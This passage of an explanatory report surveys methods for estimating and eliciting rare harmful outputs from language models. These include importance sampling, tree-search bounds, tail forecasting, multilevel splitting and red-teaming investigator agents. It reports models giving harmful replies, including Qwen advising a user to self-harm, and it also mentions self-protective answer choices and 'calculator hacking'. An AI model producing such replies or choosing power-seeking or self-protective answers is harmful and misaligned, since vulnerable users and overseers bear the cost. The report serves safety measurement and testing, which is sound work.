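| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The first row implies that a change of wording made a harmful reply 300 million times as likely, but that ratio depends on the figure of 5 × 10⁻¹², which nobody can check. The zero for Qwen presumably means only that none of the sampled replies was harmful. Picking the worst of 25 uncertain estimates also tends to give too high a figure. The high figures are easy to check by plain sampling, though, and the researchers did so for 100 requests, drawing 100 replies to each version. Switching from the original wording to the worst rewording raised the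 share of requests that got at least one harmful reply from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

An elicitation probability therefore applies only to the exact text of a prompt. If Google replayed Reddy's conversation and found a tiny probability, it would learn little about the probability for another student who asked the same questions in slightly different words. It would need estimates for many prompts, and each would have to take little compute.

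### Retraining a copy of the model

Steering can change the model in only a limited number of ways. Yang and colleagues instead retrain a copy of the model until it produces the rare event often, and use the copy as the proposal. In each of 300 steps, the copy writes 128 replies, and the software adjusts the copy's parameters, the internal numbers it learned in training, to increase

stand-in score − λ × divergence

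The stand-in is a smooth measure that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, such as the average log-probability the copy gives to a particular word. The copy needs it because the event itself happens too rarely at first to learn from. The divergence measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's. Subtracting it discourages the copy from putting all its probability on one easy way of producing the event.

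The number λ sets the balance between the two. The software raises it when the weights in the latest batch become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary. The researchers acknowledge that checking the weights can't detect routes that the copy never takes. In the example of the two kinds of harmful reply, if the copy produced only abusive replies, their weights would be perfectly even.

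To test a method on one-in-a-billion events, the researchers needed to know the right answers. For most of their tests, the event was that a particular token appears somewhere in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. They didn't have to wait for the token to appear, because at every step the model states how likely it is to come next. For each ordinary reply, they added up these probabilities until the token appeared or the reply ended, and then they averaged the sums over about a million replies:

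probability of the event = average of [sum of P(token next | text so far) over the steps before it first appears]

Even replies without the token contribute to this average, so it is accurate to about 1% for events with a probability near 10⁻⁹. If a harm were a single forbidden token, a developer could use the same shortcut and wouldn't need a proposal.

The 319 test events also included combinations of three words and high scores on a simple profanity detector. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For ten single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token replies from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 replies to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Retraining the copy takes most of the computing, and including it reduced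 the saving to about 950-fold. Across all 80 single-token tests with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the median saving was 5,670-fold.

The estimates are still rough. With 128 replies each, 95% of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events fell within a factor of about 15 of the truth, so a true rate of one in a billion might be estimated as between one in 15 billion and one in 67 million. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-billion one, but not to show whether an update had halved the rate. The method wastes computing on common events. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, it used about 60 times as much computing as plain sampling.

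The savings shrink as the event gets more complicated. Counting the retraining, the saving was 35-fold for the rarest event in which three words had to appear in a set order, and 11-fold for the rarest in which they could appear in any order. The drop was probably in part because the copy had to cover more ways the event could happen. A cruel or dangerous reply can take far more forms than three words in any order, so the savings for real harms may be much smaller, and the estimates less reliable.

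A developer would also need a suitable stand-in. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step towards the harm. An AI agent can't destroy a database without issuing a delete command, for example, so a developer could train the copy to issue more of them. It is harder to think of a necessary step towards telling a student that he is a waste of resources. A stand-in based on insults would miss a gently worded version of that message.

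### Changing one reply a little at a time

Dorman and colleagues use a method from statistical physics that needs neither a steered model nor a retrained one. It starts with an ordinary reply, cuts it off at a random point and lets the original model write a new ending. The software then scores the new reply on whatever property is of interest. If the score is higher, the new reply replaces the old one. If it is lower, the new reply still replaces the old one with probability

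e^(b × (new score − old score))

where b is a positive number that sets how hard the process pushes towards high scores. If b is 0.5, the software accepts a reply that scores two points lower 37% of the time. Accepting some steps backwards prevents the process from getting stuck on the first high-scoring reply it finds.

Repeating this many thousands of times produces a chain of replies in which high scores are common. In the long run, each reply appears in the chain in proportion to P(y) × e^(b × score). The software can therefore correct for the push by weighting each reply in proportion to e^(−b × score), much as in importance sampling. The researchers run chains at ten strengths in each direction and combine the results with some ordinary samples.

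They tried this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes simple stories for small children. Among other properties, they scored how hard each reply was to read, since difficult text is a failure for this model. With about 400 million tokens, plain sampling found few or no examples of the most extreme scores. The chains used about as many tokens and reached scores that were orders of magnitude less likely. Some of the least readable replies repeated a single syllable dozens of times, and the model had given them surprisingly high probabilities. A developer could block such replies by checking for repetition.

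Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. The researchers concluded that these estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude, which is about as accurate as the retrained copies. They note that the method needs only the model's replies, so outsiders could apply it to a commercial model through its ordinary interface, presumably if the interface lets them supply the beginning of a reply. Their analysis took about a billion tokens, equal to two or three seconds of Google's traffic at its 2025 rate of about 10¹⁵ tokens a month.

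The main difficulty is that the chain needs a score that rises gradually. A judge that labels replies only as harmful or harmless gives no sign that a harmless reply is getting closer to harm. Dorman and colleagues say that a developer would then have to construct a smooth substitute for the score. Yang and colleagues tested the chains with such a substitute on five of their single-token events, using somewhat more computing than their own method did:

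| True probability | Estimate from retrained copy | Estimate from chains |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains never produced any of the three rarest events. This was a small test by the inventors of a rival method, who used the same settings for every event. Longer or better-tuned chains might have done better. But the zeros are worrying because a chain can pass the standard checks on whether it has run long enough and still have missed the event. A developer that didn't know the true probabilities could be wrongly reassured by those zeros.

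### Proving a lower limit

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply rather than estimating the probability itself. It treats the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, as Kapoor and colleagues did when they added up the probabilities of harmful openings of up to eight tokens. Its search goes as deep as 128 tokens and concentrates on the branches most likely to turn harmful.

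At each step, the software extends the most promising partial reply, favoring those that are probable and that produce internal activity resembling the activity behind known harmful replies. When the judge labels a partial reply harmful, the software adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it. Suppose the search finds three separate harmful openings with probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.5 × 10⁻⁷. The probability of a harmful reply must then be at least 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. This lower bound holds even if the search missed other harmful replies, though a poor search gives a weaker bound.

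Importance sampling offers no such guarantee, since any one estimate may be too high. A conventional 95% confidence interval will be wrong up to one time in twenty, and its lower end stays at zero until a harmful reply appears. In one test, the researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B a dangerous request at temperature 1 and allowed each method about 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found nothing harmful, so it showed only that the probability was probably at most 5.2%. The tree search proved that it was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. For a request to Phi-4, the proven minimum was only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the upper end of the plain sampling interval was 26%.

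The proof relies on the judge labelling replies accurately, and on a reply that has become harmful staying harmful however it continues. Most of the tests used a short list of forbidden words as the judge, which meets the second condition because a word can't disappear from a reply. But such a judge would also flag a refusal that mentioned one of the words. Abuse is harder to handle because a reply that begins "You may feel that you are a burden" could go on to be cruel or kind. A judge that flagged the opening would make the proven minimum too high.

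If the labels are reliable, a proven minimum rate of harmful replies makes it much harder to say that nobody could have foreseen the harm. If users sent the request to Llama-3.2-3B ten million times, the developer should expect at least four harmful replies. The search also shows how these replies arise. In one case, it found an odd token that led the model to comply whenever it appeared. The token was improbable, but it was always among the ten most likely at a certain point. The developer could train the model to avoid it.

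A developer needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply to call the risk on a prompt negligible, and the tree can't provide a useful one. Proving that the probability is below one in a billion would require finding and judging harmless replies that together account for all but a billionth of the total probability, and there are far too many of them. Plain sampling does provide an upper bound, but by the rule of three it would take about three billion harmless replies to that prompt, with no harmful ones, to get the bound that low.

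## Estimating risk across prompts and forecasting it at scale

An elicitation probability applies to only one exact prompt, and users send billions of different ones, so nobody can test them all in advance. But a developer can measure the elicitation probabilities for a sample of prompts and use the highest ones to estimate how much higher they would go in a far larger set.

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a method for forecasting risk across many more prompts than were tested. If 1,000 test prompts all get harmless replies, the riskiest prompt may have had a 5% chance of a harmful reply or a one-in-a-billion chance. Because the replies look the same in both cases, the method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a harmful reply. The way these probabilities rise among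 the riskiest prompts in the sample gives some idea of what a larger sample would contain. Engineers similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any query in the deployment. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is again the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each query once.

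Suppose that 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. The worst-query risk is 0.1%, the behavior frequency at a 50% threshold is zero, and the aggregate risk is 63%. If instead one query has an elicitation probability of 63% and the other 999 have a probability of zero, the aggregate risk is the same, but the worst-query risk is 63% and the behavior frequency is one in a thousand. A developer could fairly call a harmful output a fluke in the first case, but hardly in the second, where anyone who sends that one query will probably get a harmful reply.

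### A straight line through the riskiest prompts

Elicitation probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because the projected values can exceed 1. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. If this threshold kept rising a hundredfold each time prompts became ten times rarer, it would be 0.01 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, 1 for the riskiest in 100,000 and an impossible 100 for the riskiest in a million.

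Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises without limit as p approaches one, so a forecast score always converts back to a probability below 100%. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score s follows a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

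For the score that one query in n exceeds, the share is 1/n and its logarithm is −log n. Solving for s gives:

s = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Because a is negative, this score rises in a straight line with log n.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the flood estimates. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws tends towards one of three distributions as the number of draws grows. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, with a location μ and a scale β, for which:

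share above s = 1 − exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(s − μ)/β)

The approximation works for large s because 1 − exp(−x) is very close to x when x is tiny. The logarithm of the right-hand side is −(s − μ)/β, which is a straight line in s. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing used. The analogy is suggestive at best, so we should judge the method mainly by how accurate its forecasts are.

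In the example, −log p is 13.8 for the top 1% of prompts and 9.2 for the top 0.1%, which is two-thirds as much. If the scores follow a straight line, −log p shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Queries | −log p for the riskiest | Score | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 (forecast) |
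| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1 million | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 (forecast) |

The researchers fit their line to the ten highest scores in the test set, not two points, but the extrapolation works the same way. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the figure for the top 1% were three times as high, the line would be flatter and the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 0.017 to 0.008. If that figure were a third as high, the forecast would rise to 0.03.

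The average elicitation probability along this curve is about 1.3 in a million per query, so the expected number of harmful outputs is 0.13 for 100,000 queries and 1.3 for a million. More than 90% of the harmful outputs would come from the riskiest one in 1,000 queries, and more than 60% from the riskiest one in 10,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably include none from that riskiest one in 10,000. A developer that sampled one reply to each of 1,000 queries would see no harmful outputs 99.9% of the time.

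### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. A model without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each request, and the researchers removed any that gave away the answer. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. In most tests, they counted only one fixed sentence per request as the harmful output. The probability of a fixed sentence can be calculated in a single pass through the model, whereas estimating the probability of any harmful reply takes many samples.

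The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. The baseline, a bell curve fitted to all the scores in the test set, gave ordinary queries as much influence as risky ones. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they give developers false reassurance.

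The next table converts the average errors into factors, so 10 means that forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behavior frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

A typical error of a factor of 47 is surprising when 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of more than 2,000. Many of those misses probably made little practical difference, because the probability of one exact sentence is often tiny whether or not the forecast is right. The typical error in the worst-query risk fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

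In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted a reply as a success if it contained the key piece of information. The typical error was only a factor of 1.5, presumably in part because the highest probabilities were large and left less room for error. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would have more than a 50% chance of success.

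They also varied the standing instructions that companies give a model and forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-protective answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no instruction in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 points for their forecasts and 18 for the baseline.

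None of these deployments was more than about a thousand times as large as its test set. A day of ChatGPT traffic at the 2025 volume is three million times as large as a test set of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues think their method would extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but a trend that holds over three orders of magnitude may not hold over the next three. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source. Real users change what they ask as they find new uses for a model, and people who want to misuse it change their approach after each refusal.

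Angell and colleagues have since made forecasts without relying on a fixed sentence. They took their importance-sampling estimates for the reworded requests, 7,725 in all, and used a random 30% of them to forecast the other 70%. If a share F of the test queries have an elicitation probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is:

1 − Fⁿ

The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and because each request had 25 versions, almost every request in the deployment set also appeared in the test set with different wording.

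### When the test set lacks the dangerous prompts

The method did worse on messages from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on messages with a toxicity label from WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Sheahan and Carroll replayed. They forecast the highest probability that any message would lead a model to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, a line fitted to 250 messages underestimated the probability for the riskiest of 2,050 others by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large. They chose that case to illustrate a large error, so most of the errors were presumably smaller.

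The same paper helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were usually too high and these were too low. Chance variation in a small test set tends to push the forecast up, by an amount that depends little on the model. If the true curve bends, the forecast can err in either direction. If the deployment contains a dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks, the forecast will be too low.

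Missing prompts are the most worrying of these for a developer. Suppose that, in the worked example, one query in 20,000 is unusual, such as a message in a language the model knows badly, and that each of these queries has a 30% chance of getting a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the line will still forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 queries. The deployment will contain about five of the unusual queries, with a worst-query risk of at least 30%, and these will produce 1.5 harmful outputs on average. Fitting a more sophisticated curve won't help if the model's behavior on rare prompts can't be predicted from its behavior on common ones.

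Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself to make the forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment results from the test results, and train the model to reduce the error. They tried this on a small model instructed to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately hard attacks, and 0.32% were much stronger ones. The training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic messages, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

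Without safeguards, this training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one early run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers have trained models only up to 8 billion parameters, but if the technique works on larger ones, developers will have some control over how foreseeable their models' failures are, and it will be harder for them to present unpredictability as unavoidable.

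### Estimating an output without ever finding it

Another line of research estimates what share of prompts will trigger a particular output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called this low probability estimation and compared two ways to do it. They used greedy decoding, so the only randomness was in which prompt was drawn.

One approach is to search for prompts that trigger the output. The software changes a prompt's tokens to make the output more likely, then weights each success by how probable that prompt was under the original distribution. This is importance sampling, as for a fixed prompt, except that the software alters the distribution of prompts instead of replies.

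The other approach, activation extrapolation, works even if none of the sampled prompts makes the model pick the target token. The researchers run random prompts through the model and record its internal activity just before it picks a token. They fit a distribution to these records and calculate how much of it falls where the model would pick the target token. In their best version, they split each record into two parts and combine every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

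Wu and Hilton use a hash function, a program that scrambles its input into a fixed-length code, to explain why anyone would want to estimate risk without searching for dangerous inputs. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A model could likewise have a dangerous trigger that nobody can find but whose probability researchers can estimate.

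In their tests, however, searching worked best, followed by activation extrapolation and then plain sampling. They used models with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of random text, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random prompts, then allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. These conditions were very artificial, since each token of a prompt was independent of the others and the rare event was a single token, which a developer could block.

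### Reaching a rare event in stages

Later work revisited that ranking with a technique called multilevel splitting, which replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones:

P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2) × …

The method starts with 1,000 random cases and scores how close each comes to the event. It keeps the top 100, and the lowest score among them defines level 1. It then makes small random changes to these 100 cases, rejecting any change that takes a case below level 1, until there are 1,000 cases again. The top 100 of those define level 2, and so on. Each level has a probability of one in ten given the level before, so six levels reach a one-in-a-million event. That takes 5,500 cases, whereas plain sampling would need a million on average to produce one example. The score has to rise gradually as a case gets closer to the event,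 as with the chains Dorman and colleagues used.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to a model's internal activity and repeated Wu and Hilton's comparison in July 2026. They also questioned how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods, which was with the penalty:

penalty = r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability ÷ estimate

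An exact estimate gets no penalty, one ten times too high gets 1.4, one ten times too low gets 6.7, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. The searches often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer couldn't fit such a formula because it wouldn't know those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu's penalty stays finite when an estimate is zero, and users can choose how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. Without the adjustment, searching looked much less reliable because it often found no examples of the rarest events. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation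 on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation did best because it usually overestimated. People who might be harmed by a model and a company that wants to avoid false alarms could therefore reasonably prefer different methods.

These results come from the same artificial setting as Wu and Hilton's. Splitting can also reach internal activity that no actual text would produce. The true probabilities are themselves uncertain for the rarest events, since an event with a one-in-a-billion chance occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

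RareTrap, a method from September 2026, applies splitting to text prompts. It needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often models write extremely long replies or get stuck repeating themselves. Such replies waste computing power but rarely hurt anyone. Splitting needs a gradual score, and the length or repetitiveness of a reply provides one.

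For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the levels were reply lengths of 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. Each of the first three levels kept a tenth of the cases, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate, which took 3,700 replies, was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was about one in 76.

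These probabilities do not apply to real users, because RareTrap makes its own prompts. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens, using a small helper model's representation of its vocabulary. The strings may not make sense, and a safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the helper model changes which strings are likely, and therefore the estimates. The table shows the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens with either the tested model itself or Qwen3-0.6B as the helper.

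| Tested model | Itself as helper | Qwen3-0.6B as helper |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron's estimates in the two columns differ by a factor of 59, although the model is the same. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common yardstick for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Any per-query probability needs the same caution. If a developer reports that its model fails once in a billion queries, that figure is of little use unless the developer also specifies which queries it covers.

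In four comparisons, RareTrap's average estimates agreed with those from plain sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range those comparisons covered, and none of their published estimates is below about one in 4,300. Splitting could in principle estimate much lower probabilities, but nobody has yet shown that it accurately estimates one-in-a-billion behavior on text that people would write.

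### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

Estimating a failure rate takes less effort when the failures have something in common. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied school arithmetic problems that modern models almost always solve. "Five nines" is an engineering term for 99.999% reliability, or ten failures in a million, compared with a thousand at 99.9%.

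Researchers made roughly 100,000 versions of each of several standard word problems by varying the names and numbers. The errors were very unevenly spread across these versions. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. In a problem about making coffee, 86% of another model's errors came when the ratio of sugar to water involved one cup of water, because the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly.

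The researchers exploit this with the cross-entropy method. They start with random versions of a problem, identify which names and numbers appear in the failures, make those more likely in the next batch, and repeat this ten times. They draw at least a tenth of the final sample from the original distribution to reduce the risk of missing other kinds of failure, and correct the failure rate with importance weights. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision, but the reduction was less than 20-fold for every other pairing of model and problem.

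Two models that both scored above 99.9% on one problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference that an ordinary test would miss. For model-problem pairings with no failures in a million runs, the failure rate was probably below about five in a million. That is better than 99.999% reliability, but a million runs were too few to establish whether the rate was as low as one in a million.

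In this study, a model failed a question if the majority of up to 24 answers to it was wrong. Voting removes most one-off slips caused by sampling and leaves the mistakes that a model makes nearly every time it sees a certain input. Chance is a poor excuse for these mistakes because it affected only who would type that input. The developer could have found the pattern and trained the model to avoid it.

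The study doesn't show how many harmful chatbot replies are of this kind. Its method needs a list of variables to adjust, such as names and fractions, and a despairing message to a chatbot has no such list. The method also works less well without voting, because random errors make the pattern harder to see. But if dangerous replies cluster in even a roughly similar way, many that look like isolated flukes will share a cause.

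### What a developer could know before release

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its new model will abuse a user who has done nothing to provoke it, as Gemini seems to have done to Vidhay Reddy. The developer samples one reply from the new model to each of a million messages taken from conversations with an earlier model. If none of the replies is abusive, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three abusive replies per million. At 3 billion messages a day, that could still mean up to 9,000 abusive replies daily.

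Estimating the elicitation probability of each message would let the developer forecast further ahead. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many messages as they sampled, so a million test messages could support a forecast for a billion, or eight hours of traffic. Forecasting a year's traffic, about 1.1 trillion messages, without exceeding the tested range would require about a billion test messages. Running one pass per message to estimate the probability of a single fixed sentence would be practical, but it would miss nearly every way of being abusive. Sampling 100 replies to each message would use as much computing as about a month of ordinary service.

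The forecast would still be rough. If it predicted 30 abusive replies a day, the true number might be 3 or 300, and occasionally the error would be much larger. The forecast therefore couldn't show that the model meets a limit of ten a day, but it would undermine a claim that nobody could have foreseen such replies, because even the lower figure means several every day.

A developer has a better excuse for harms that it had no reason to look for. It can't estimate the probability of a behavior that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's researchers, for example, would not have had a score for calculator hacking before someone noticed it. Unusual prompts are also easy to miss. If one in a million messages is of a certain kind, a sample of a million has a 37% chance of containing none, even though users would send about 3,000 of them a day.

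That excuse weakens quickly, because a failure that a developer couldn't have foreseen at release might be quite predictable a week later. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which would let a developer see that its model was getting close to a harmful output before it produced one. Live traffic also includes the unusual prompts that the test set lacked, in their true proportions. Within a day, the developer of a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT would have 3,000 times as many real messages to study as it had in its test.

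## Searching for rare harmful outputs

A developer can look for the prompts its model handles worst without waiting for users to send them. In a method researchers call elicitation, a second model writes prompts meant to bring out a particular kind of bad reply, and a judge scores the replies. The second model learns from the scores, either through training or by reading them before its next attempt, and writes more effective prompts.

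A successful search proves that the model can produce a harmful output, and usually supplies a prompt that will produce it again. It doesn't show how often users will get that output, because the model running the search picked prompts to elicit it. Eshra and colleagues write that such a search "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation" of its results.

Suppose a model gives an abusive reply half the time to a certain kind of message, and one message in 100 million is of that kind. A random sample of a million replies has only a 0.5% chance of revealing the fault. A search that finds the right kind of message will reveal it in about two tries, but the result would be the same if only one message in a quadrillion were of that kind. At 3 billion messages a day, the model would give 15 abusive replies a day at the first frequency and one about every 1,800 years at the second.

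### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to write the prompts. They began by running the usual process backwards. They collected prompts and a target model's replies to them, and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. Next, the investigator wrote several prompts for each desired reply, and the researchers trained it to prefer the ones that made the reply most likely. It tended to settle on a single trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence, so later rounds of training penalized strategies that earlier rounds had found. The full objective was to maximize:

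average of log P(reply | prompt) + β₁ × variety − β₂ × unnaturalness

Variety is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when the investigator writes many different ones. Unnaturalness is the average of −log P(prompt), which is high when the target model assigns low probability to the prompts. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much each term counts.

For behaviors that no single sentence captures, the researchers described the behavior in words and used a judge to decide whether the model showed it. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 3,600 common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of disordered behavior from a psychiatric manual. The investigator got the model to support 85% of the misconceptions and show 81% of the disordered behaviors with at least one of 25 prompts for each. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, about 7% would be enough to reach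 85% in 25 tries.

The prompts were in readable English but not necessarily typical. One successful prompt was a first-person account of turning into a vampire after a bite. The model played along, and the judge counted the response as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, though most readers would call it fiction.

### A lower bound from natural prompts

The penalty on unnatural prompts also has a mathematical use. When both weights are 1, the objective becomes a lower bound on the logarithm of the behavior's probability. Let P(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen prompt is x, e(x) its elicitation probability, and Q(x) the chance that the investigator writes it. Then:

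log(per-query probability) ≥ average of log[P(x) × e(x) ÷ Q(x)] over prompts drawn from Q

Without the logarithms, the average on the right would equal the per-query probability, as in importance sampling, or be lower if the investigator never wrote some of the dangerous prompts. Taking logarithms before averaging can only lower the result.

Suppose the investigator writes 100 different prompts equally often, so Q(x) is 0.01 for each, and each makes up one in 100 million of users' prompts. Half of the 100 are strong prompts, with an elicitation probability of 40%, and half are weak ones, with 0.1%. The quantity in square brackets is 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the strong prompts and 10⁻⁹ for the weak ones. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 2 × 10⁻⁸, so at 3 billion messages a day the model must produce at least 60 harmful outputs a day. If training leads the investigator to drop the weak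 prompts, Q(x) rises to 0.02 for each strong prompt and the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 600 harmful outputs a day. Prompts that the investigator never found can only increase the actual number.

P(x) is the weak point, because Li and colleagues used the target model's probability for the prompt's text, which isn't how often people send it. One in 100 million is also a very high probability for one exact wording. A message of 50 tokens, each with a 10% chance given the ones before, has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. An investigator would have to cover an enormous number of variants to get a useful bound.

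Counting categories of messages is more practical. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries that lead a model to break its developer's rules for its character. If a category makes up one in a million messages and 5% of those messages get a harmful reply, the per-query probability of a harmful reply is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸. At 3 billion messages a day, that is at least 150 harmful replies daily. A developer can estimate the category's share by counting how many messages in its own traffic belong to it.

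### The propensity bound

A search for very rare behavior is hard to start. Suppose one prompt elicits the behavior with probability one in a million and another with probability one in 10,000. The second is a hundred times as likely to elicit it, but 100 replies to either prompt will almost certainly all be harmless, so the investigator can't tell which prompt to build on.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that took part in the work on investigator agents, developed what it calls the propensity bound to deal with this. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that the lab draws replies from a separate proposal model and uses them to calculate a lower bound, which gives the investigator a smoother reward. The same kind of inequality applies, with replies in place of prompts. If the proposal R writes only harmful replies y to a prompt x, then:

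log e(x) ≥ average of log[P(y | x) ÷ R(y | x)] over replies drawn from R

A poor proposal makes the bound too low, but any improvement in the bound is still a sign of progress for the investigator. Transluce's version bounds both how often and how strongly replies match a description, according to 3Blue1Brown's profile of the lab, *3b1b Talent*. The lab tested Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and trained its investigators to write realistic prompts. Some ordinary-seeming prompts led models to encourage self-harm. In Schwettmann's example, the investigator wrote as an anxious, depressed user, and Qwen advised the user to cut themselves as a reminder that they were still alive.

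The bound therefore concerns replies to prompts that the investigator has found. Schwettmann says these techniques don't establish how likely such situations are in the real world. To estimate this, she suggests measuring behavior on real users' data or building realistic simulations of users.

### Bloom

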